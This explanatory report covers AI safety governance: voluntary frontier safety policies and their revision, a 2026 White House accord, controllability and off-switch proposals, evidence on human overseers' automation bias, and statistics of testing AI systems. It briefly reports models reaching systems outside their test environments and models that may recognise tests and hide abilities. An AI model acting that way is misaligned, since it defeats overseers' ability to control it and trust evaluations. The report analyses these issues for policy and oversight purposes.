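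*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison, covers the policies of 12 companies. Ten of them were among the 16 original Seoul signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, do not appear. Eight of the 12 policies include conditions for halting development; the exceptions are those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Only six of the 16 signatories therefore appear in the comparison with a rule for stopping development.

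In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. None scored above 35%, and the lowest scored 8%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts considered 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) received grades in the D range. None of the eight scored above a D for "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

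Unlike the White House scores, the results from Stelling and the index's reviewers measure whether companies follow what the reviewers regard as good practice. A company could therefore keep every promise it had made and still get a D. The results are better evidence of how little the companies had promised than of broken promises.

### How developers rewrote their stopping rules

A company that writes its own stopping rule can also change it. All 12 policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include provisions for updates, so rewriting a rule doesn't usually break the policy. Allowing updates makes sense because a test designed for the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026, and a company that could never amend its framework would probably promise little in it.

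Two revisions went beyond such maintenance. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safeguards against severe harm. The clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, a competitor's weaker safeguards can now lead OpenAI to relax its own.

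Anthropic made a larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped, and that a single company could not meet the most demanding security requirements without help. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. The new policy also gave Anthropic new duties, including publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

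Kaplan's explanation is close to the critics' premise about competition, and it may be right. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world could end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and customers or officials who had relied on that promise had no way to object. The same reasoning supports a rule that binds every developer.

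### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes voluntarily delayed releasing a model because of its risks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive material. Over nine months it released larger and larger versions while it looked for misuse. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

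Anthropic's policy also had an effect before the company rewrote it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required for models that could give such help, including filters on dangerous answers and tighter security for the weights. No authority had ordered this. This counts against Munn's view that such principles are useless, although the rule that worked here was much more specific than a principle.

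In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because attackers might exploit its skill at hacking, according to Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in finding them, so the caution was more than marketing. The decision also seems to have influenced Washington, but The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the order President Trump eventually signed only asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release.

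The restraint was temporary, and Anthropic alone decided when to end it. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay could still have been very useful if it gave the selected organisations time to repair their most serious flaws, and two months may have been enough for that.

In each of these cases the company's managers believed there was a danger and were willing to accept the downsides of caution. The cases show that voluntary restraint happens, but not how often managers faced a similar choice and went ahead, because a company rarely announces that it considered a delay and rejected it.

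### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new agreement at the White House. News reports called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the full title as "The White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use that term for AI. "The White House accord" is a convenient short form.

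The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, attended the event but didn't sign. The text is one page long, with the signatures on a separate page.

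It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
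2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The language on hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached systems outside their test environments.

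This is a sensible design for a company's internal governance. The second and third layers guard against a team that approves its own work, and the fourth gives worried staff and auditors someone above the managers to report to. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee might have intervened if it had received those warnings.

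The accord is weak as a form of enforceable control. It describes the checks only in general terms, so companies can set very different standards for what their controls should catch. An outside auditor examines the controls, which is an advance on the 2023 text, but the findings go to the company's own board. None of the four layers includes a report to the public or to a government agency. Only the company has the power to stop dangerous work. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

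Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, but Kanchwala reports that it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force. Part of Trump's case for self-policing, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, was that the models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to "get into" them. The difficulty is real, and any regulator would have to hire people who can overcome it. But the accord already relies on an external auditor to assess a developer's controls, and it isn't obvious why an auditor working for a government could not do the same.

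Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A public promise that a company never meant to keep may be deceptive, so a signature on the accord could have some legal force if an agency chose to act on it.

Supporters disagree about how much the accord achieves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of frontier models, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg used the same words. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as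 "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics mostly object to what the commitments leave out. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, likes the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. This small change to the text would matter in practice because the agency would learn of a problem even if the board preferred to keep it quiet. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Sacks has replied that existing laws would punish companies for neglecting security. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

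The accord says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), which came out earlier that month, warns against leaving such a step open indefinitely. It argues that soft law was never meant to be permanent, and that treating it as permanent leads to a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability. On this point, the accord does poorly by Floridi's signs that a declaration may lead to action, because it says only "eventually" and gives no timetable.

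LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed to deadlines for several safety measures. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators should be in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Even so, they improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring progress. In January 2027 a journalist can ask each company whether it has an outside evaluator, and a refusal to answer would be informative. It will take longer to find out whether the evaluators are any good.

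### The Dumfries House Principles

Around the time the task force set its deadlines, several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. The principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had held a meeting on AI about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

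The developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. The other principles include prudence, fairness, human dignity and environmental protection. LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding the text is.

Most of this would have fitted into the European expert group's 2019 guidelines, but now companies that build the most capable models have themselves signed a promise that humans will stay in control. Their signatures make it easier to embarrass them later, but don't settle what would count as losing control. Two months earlier, four of the five companies named above had signed an accord that was partly a response to models doing things their developers had not intended.

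## Controls built into the AI system

A company that promises to keep humans in control of its AI still has to give operators ways to detect a malfunction and regain control. *Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) proposes making this the main goal, on the assumption that no AI system should be presumed trustworthy. Under this approach, most of the qualities on the trustworthy-AI lists matter mainly when they serve that goal.

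### What the proposal gives up

The paper argues that developers can't meet some of the usual requirements in practice. A deep learning model may have billions of adjustable numbers, and even its developers often can't say why it gave a particular answer. The paper also questions whether companies will choose an explainable system over a more powerful one while the rules are loosely worded and competitors are less careful.

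Kieseberg and colleagues relax several requirements, even where these don't conflict with one another:

- Explainability becomes one possible means of control, useful where it is available.
- Transparency also loses its status as a requirement, because human decision-makers forget things and rely on intuition too.
- Security gives way where operators need an override, since a fully hardened system might lock out the people trying to stop it.
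- Privacy depends on the use, though developers should protect it as well as they can.
- Environmental and societal well-being drops out, because the authors find it too debatable in fields such as defence and a poor fit with a method for controlling systems.

Their example for explainability is a cancer-detection system, where they would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy to get explanations. If the share of cancers detected fell by that much, the system would miss 100 more of every 1,000 patients with cancer, and few patients would accept that. But the ten points are an illustration, and they don't name a real system in which explanations reduce accuracy that much. The accuracy of the software alone is also the wrong measure if a doctor makes the final diagnosis, because an explanation might help the doctor catch a mistake.

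Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger defend the idea in a shorter article by comparing AI with people. People can rarely explain how they reached a decision, so others check whether the decision was roughly right, and correct it or hold the person responsible if it wasn't. Similarly, most people know little about digestion but can tell when something is badly wrong with theirs. The comparison works well for detecting errors but less well for responsibility, because software can't lose its licence or pay damages, and the proposal leaves open who should be held responsible for the software.

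### From alarm to correction

The first step is to detect errors. An explanation of the model's reasoning, when available, is one of the most powerful tools for this. Otherwise, operators can use sanity checks, which are limits that any correct answer must respect. A diagnosis of testicular cancer in a biological woman fails such a check, and so might a forecast of phone traffic that is far too high for a public holiday. Factories already use similar checks on sensor readings. Operators can also train a second model on different data, perhaps with fewer or simpler features, and treat a large disagreement between the two models as a warning.

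The paper then lists ways to correct a system or take it out of use. Rules that outrank the model, called "divine rules", can steer it during training, or overrule its decision and raise a warning. Developers can also train a model to avoid specified outcomes, or "non-goals", although a system that keeps learning may not keep avoiding them. Fail-safes act automatically when a specified event occurs, and can reset the model or shut it down. For some uses, especially military ones, the paper suggests a "destructive backdoor" that lets an operator switch the AI off completely. The later article adds a non-AI alternative that does the same job, even if its results are less exact.

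All of this depends on records of which decisions the AI made, whether another process interfered, and which data the AI had used by then. Kieseberg and colleagues stress the data because a model's behaviour depends on its training as much as on its code. Retraining can change a system's behaviour even if its code stays the same, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

A hospital laboratory could combine these techniques as follows, although the paper doesn't trace a single case from alarm to outcome. The laboratory's AI sorts biopsy slides into "cancer" and "clear". It marks one patient's slide as clear, but a second model, trained on slides from another hospital, flags it. A rule keeps the result out of the patient's file, which shows it as pending. A pathologist, whose diagnosis is final, then reads the slide without seeing either model's answer. If the pathologist finds cancer,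 the patient learns of it a day or two late instead of receiving a false all-clear.

The head of the laboratory separately decides whether to keep using the AI. Suppose three more cancers turn up in the same way, and the records show that all four slides came from a scanner installed ten days earlier. The head takes the AI out of service, and the pathologists go back to reading every slide. They also use the records to find everyone whose slide went through that scanner, reread those slides, and call back any patient who received a wrong result.

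The second model will catch only some of the main model's errors. Suppose the main model misses 50 of 1,000 patients with cancer, and the second model misses 15% of cancers. If their errors were unrelated, both models would miss only seven or eight patients, and the other 42 or so would trigger an alarm. But a faint tumour is hard for any model to detect. If the second model missed half of the 50, 25 patients would get a false all-clear without an alarm. The second model would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 10% of 9,000 healthy patients, the pathologists would have up to 900 extra slides to read.

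### Testing the proposal

An intruder could also exploit an emergency override, and the authors acknowledge that most security researchers would call it a weakness. The risk depends on what the override can do. An intruder who can only switch off the cancer software can delay results, which is serious in a hospital, but one who can steer its answers could change diagnoses without anyone noticing. The paper includes that kind of override too, under the name "logical backdoor". A documented off switch that only named staff can use, and that records each use, carries much less risk.

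The paper contains no experiments. It is presented as a starting point for discussion, with a request for other researchers to contribute tests and case studies. A hospital therefore can't learn from it how many failures the checks would catch, how many false alarms they would raise, or whether busy staff would respond. Some of the techniques have a long record in industry, but the paper doesn't show that they can replace explanations in a complex system.

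The later article's test for failure can also miss consistent bias. The article tells operators to look for behaviour that deviates too far from what is intended or typical, but if a recruitment system has always marked women down, doing so again is typical. To detect the bias, the operator needs a target that includes fairness, which reintroduces one of the requirements on the lists. A rejected applicant may also want an explanation in order to challenge the decision, even if the operator doesn't need one to control the system.

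Correcting an AI system after it fails doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. A surgeon can't put back an organ removed because of a wrong diagnosis. The check has to come before the action, which is possible with a biopsy because the result can wait a day, but a car's braking system has to act immediately. Shutting a system down can also be dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane. And a hospital that has let most of its pathologists go because the AI did their work may have nobody to take over when it switches the AI off.

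The checks are also easiest to write for narrow systems. The cancer software has two possible answers, and a laboratory knows roughly how often to expect each. A general-purpose AI model can both write computer code and advise on a contract, so no simple range covers every correct answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that the most capable models are also becoming harder to monitor.

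Even if all the techniques worked, only the operator could use them. Forcing an unwilling operator to use them would require another law, such as one that lets a government order a shutdown.

### Tao's claim of complete control

The decision analyst Yong Tao makes a bolder claim. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, argues that the law should govern what AI systems decide to do, and not what they are capable of, just as it governs people's actions and leaves their thoughts alone. The paper proposes six "AI mandates". Developers would build three of them into AI systems:

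1. Existing ethics, laws and regulations limit what the system may do.
2. Humans can intervene and override a system that could cause serious damage or death.
3. The system needs a user's authorisation for the resources it uses, so that withholding them works as an off switch.

Society would establish the other three:

4. AI has a class of identity separate from that of humans.
5. AI may not own resources.
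6. AI may not vote or hold official office.

Tao argues that AI is software that runs on chips and electricity supplied by people, and that it can move a physical object only if people have connected that object to a digital control. Even a superintelligent system should therefore be unable to operate an off switch that works only by hand. Tao distinguishes between cutting the power to the machinery, which stops a car's motor, for example, and cutting the power to the chips, which stops the AI itself.

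The word "completely" is too strong, given the paper's own qualifications. Tao concedes that the six mandates are not exhaustive, that even developers don't fully understand their largest models, and that an AI might persuade people to act for it. Tao proposes severe penalties for people who help an AI get around its controls, and says the remaining risk would come from human error. That risk could still be very large, because a switch that works only by hand depends entirely on the person operating it.

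The physical argument also covers only some kinds of harm. A model that breaks into a bank's computers can do damage without moving anything. Cutting the power to one data centre doesn't stop copies of the model running elsewhere, and Tao accepts that shutting down a model in the cloud may be difficult.

Tao leaves several important thresholds to the market, including how much potential damage should make an intervention option compulsory. Waymo's driverless taxis have a "Pull Aside" button, and Tao takes the large number of rides as a sign that at least some people accept this level of control. Passengers who dislike it can travel another way, but a cyclist next to the taxi has no such choice, and the number of rides doesn't show whether cyclists accept it.

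The first mandate has a similar weakness. Traffic law is fairly definite, so a carmaker can program most of it. But Tao expects developers to choose which ethical norms to enforce, perhaps guided by customer feedback, so the decision returns to the company. For chatbots, Tao suggests scoring each draft answer for breaches and having the model rewrite it until the score is acceptable or time runs out. If time runs out first, the last draft may still contain breaches.

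Tao's scheme gives outsiders a larger role than Kieseberg and colleagues do. Independent parties would test the intervention options and off switches. If a system broke a law through its own decision, the developer would have to correct every copy and have it recertified before further use. These parts of the scheme could become enforceable controls if a legislature adopted them and gave someone the power to refuse certification.

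### What Article 14 expects of human overseers

In both schemes, a person has to step in at the right moment. Tao mentions fatal crashes in California and Texas in which drivers using Tesla's Autopilot at night failed to take over, and concludes that designers should improve the controls and educate users. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

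*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" and seems to call for a human in each decision. Under Article 14, an overseer need not be present and can stay out of most decisions, but must be able to intervene effectively. Such an overseer may protect people better than a clerk who approves every decision without reading it, but nobody has agreed how effective the intervention must be.

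According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight works only if the system's errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them, and the available intervention helps. In the hospital, the tumour must be visible on the slide, the pathologist must have the skill and time to find it, and the false all-clear must not have gone out yet. A stop button meets only part of the last condition.

### How well people catch errors

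In a mammography experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experts notice bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
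|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

So on the 12 misleading cases, even a very experienced radiologist was right only about five times. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists would then have fewer errors to catch, but also less reason to stay alert.

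Other medical studies found smaller effects or measured them differently. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* comes closest to the biopsy example. It found that AI help could lead pathologists to make clinically important errors, and it considers young pathologists the most vulnerable. It suggests showing them the model's confidence in each answer.

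AI advice can still help overall. In the X-ray study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, the advice would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. A hospital could therefore have good reason to buy the software and still be wrong to rely on its staff to catch the errors.

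*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 requires only providers to keep overseers aware of automation bias, although deployers organise the work. Awareness may not be enough. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable.

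Explanations may not help much either. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations from an algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. This lends some support to Kieseberg and colleagues' decision to treat explainability as optional, at least as an aid to overseers.

The evidence on discrimination comes from an experiment by European Commission researchers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Changing the AI had more effect than adding a human, because the fair AI reduced gender bias, though not bias about nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which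 took part in the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

People sometimes catch an AI system's errors. The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger, and UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. A driver can see the danger through the windscreen, and a welfare expert may know things about a family that the algorithm doesn't. A radiologist looking at the same image as the AI has less independent information, and a bank employee who sees one application at a time can hardly notice a pattern of discrimination across thousands.

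On this evidence, the ability to override a system is a poor measure of oversight, and the number of errors overseers catch is a better one. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will fall somewhere between checklists and experiments with real overseers. A checklist can confirm that the cancer software has a stop button. In an experiment, the hospital could mix in slides with known diagnoses and wrong AI answers, and count how many its pathologists correct. Such experiments cost more because they need people who know how to run user studies.

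According to the National Law Review, AI in medical devices falls under the later of the Act's two start dates for high-risk systems, so Article 14 won't apply to most cancer software until August 2028. For now, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes, only contracts can settle whether people could actually take over from the system. A hospital buying such software today would have to write the test into the contract and keep enough pathologists to pass it.

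## Turning broad requirements into testable rules

A carmaker and a safety inspector can agree that an emergency-braking system must be "robust" and still disagree about whether a particular system is. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find the same problem in the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, neither of which states acceptable risk as a number or gives a method for checking it. They propose that a public authority decide how often a system may fail and in what conditions that limit applies, and that engineers then test whether the system stays within it.

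### From "robust" to a test

For a braking system that uses a camera to spot pedestrians, the rule-writers have five decisions to make. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Define the harm: the car hits a pedestrian because the system didn't brake in time. Braking for no reason is a separate harm and needs its own rule, or a system could pass by braking constantly.
2. Choose a measure: the share of encounters with a pedestrian in which the system fails to brake in time.
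3. Set a risk threshold: fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 encounters.
4. Specify the test: the weather and light, the number of encounters, and who selects them.
5. State what follows from failure: the carmaker may not sell the system until it passes a new test, on encounters it hasn't seen before.

Levy and Perl give the third decision to the authority because engineering cannot determine how many failures are tolerable. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which a society does knowing that some people will still die on the roads.

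The choice of conditions matters almost as much. Levy and Perl list glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor, and weight each by how often a car meets it. Suppose glare affects 5% of encounters and the system fails in 1 in 1,000 of those. A scratched lens affects another 1%, and the system fails in 1 in 500 of those. In the remaining 94%, it fails once in 50,000. Overall it fails about 0.9 times in 10,000 encounters, so it passes. But on a street that faces the evening sun, where half of all encounters involve glare, it fails about 5 times in 10,000. To protect people on that street, an authority has to set a separate limit for glare.

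### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the inspector runs the test n times and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that makes this chance 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This bound is close to 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calculates a bound of 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50.

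Rare failures need far more tests. The figures in this table come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The last column uses 2,100 tests because the largest of the eight AI safety test sets Kaur reviewed contains that many.

| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to support a lower rate | Chance that a system with this rate passes 2,100 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
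| 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 98% |

The braking system therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for fairly common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 encounters is twice as safe as the threshold requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 test encounters without a failure. The authority could instead allow one failure in a longer test of about 47,000 encounters, which supports the same threshold, but it has to fix the length beforehand. *Physical AI* warns that bounds of this kind don't allow for stopping early, and a carmaker that could stop whenever the results looked good would be much more likely to pass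 by luck.

### When clean tests mislead

The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but chatbot tests often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others too. If 30,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's approximate correction makes them worth about 8,800 independent prompts. A test with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is likely below about 1 in 2,900.

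The tests also have to resemble real use. If 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in snow and the braking system always fails to detect pedestrians there, it fails in at least 1 encounter in 100, however many tests it passed on dry roads. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference is expected, because a test of dangerous requests should look different from ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

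Finally, the model has to behave the same way during a test as in normal use. Volkswagen's cheating software cut pollution only during tests. A capable language model may also recognise a test, and then behave better than usual or hide an ability. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they all measure how the model behaves under test. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability being tested for, and reporting how often the testers find it. That at least shows whether the procedure can detect the ability in a model that isn't hiding it.

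Skilled testers who search for failures can learn more from each trial. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign elicits no harm, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 routine prompts that elicit none. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last and so they are not independent.

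Levy and Perl hope to reach much lower failure rates. For braking, they borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion operating hours. If each test represented one hour, it would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure to support that limit with the 99% confidence they mention. Their statistical tool, RoMA, estimates the failure rate with far fewer tests. It makes many small changes to an image, records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time, fits a normal curve to those scores, and calculates how often the model would choose a wrong answer.

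The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the curve. In one check on a language model, RoMA gave a robustness score of 94.44%, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. The paper also reports no results from a real braking system, and RoMA doesn't cover deliberate attacks or fairness. The paper makes a stronger case for how it divides the work between the authority and engineers than for its threshold.

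### Principles or rules

A legislature could write all five decisions into law, or it could require systems to be robust and leave the rest to others. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. For example, a company could satisfy a rule requiring 30,000 tests by choosing easy ones. Principles adapt better, but they take more work to enforce because the regulator has to argue about each company's choices.

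Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation of the most capable models start mostly with principles and move towards rules as knowledge improves. These principles would be legally binding, unlike the voluntary lists. Regulators and independent third parties would watch closely how developers applied them, while governments urgently built up their own expertise.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

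- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

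The sixth assumption is the most doubtful. A regulator that knows too little to design a good test may also fail to notice that a company's test is weak. But finding a flaw in someone else's safety argument is often easier than writing a protocol that will suit every future model, and outside experts can help. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions may prefer more rules.

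A law can also combine the two. It could require the carmaker to run the 30,000 tests and still hold it to a general duty of safety, so that passing the tests would not excuse a danger the carmaker knew they had missed.

### How much risk may remain

Even a system that passes its tests will sometimes fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) quotes Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and lawyers disagree about how much a company must reduce the risk.

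The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) interprets this as ruling out any consideration of cost. The main alternative, which comes from safety engineering, is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

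Suppose an extra sensor adds €200 to the price of a car. If it prevents one death for every 10,000 cars, it costs €2 million per life saved, and a carmaker would struggle to justify leaving it out under either standard. If it prevents one death for every 10 million cars, it costs €2 billion per life saved. The carmaker could then leave it out under ALARP, but a strict reading of "as far as possible" would still require the carmaker to fit it and then look for the next improvement.

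Europe has already applied the strict reading to medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, and a later clarification excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies will weigh costs whatever the law says, and that making them do so openly is better.

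A good objection is that the carmaker saves the €200, while the pedestrian bears the extra risk and has no part in the calculation. Costs and benefits are also hard to compare when the harm is discrimination, which has no accepted price. Fraser and Bello y Villarino partly answer these objections by calling for regulators to give guidance and for the people affected to have a real say.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, contains wording that supports both sides. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which doesn't mention cost. But the duty covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which suggests that cost may count. The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" also doesn't specify who judges. Since the Act lets most providers certify their own systems, the company will usually be the first to decide.

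### A list of 42 controls

Companies also need to know what their staff should do. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) offers a single set of actions that covers both a company's risks and its legal duties. It describes 50 ways AI can cause harm or trouble, grouped into 15 types, and matches them to 42 controls. All three authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

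The controls are much more concrete than the trustworthiness requirements. The first, on access, requires a company to decide who may use the AI system, set up secure logins, record who uses it, and review the arrangements regularly. It also lists the evidence to keep, such as configuration files and audit logs, which an inspector can ask for. Each control addresses about four of the 50 scenarios on average, and the control on attacking one's own system to find weaknesses addresses eight.

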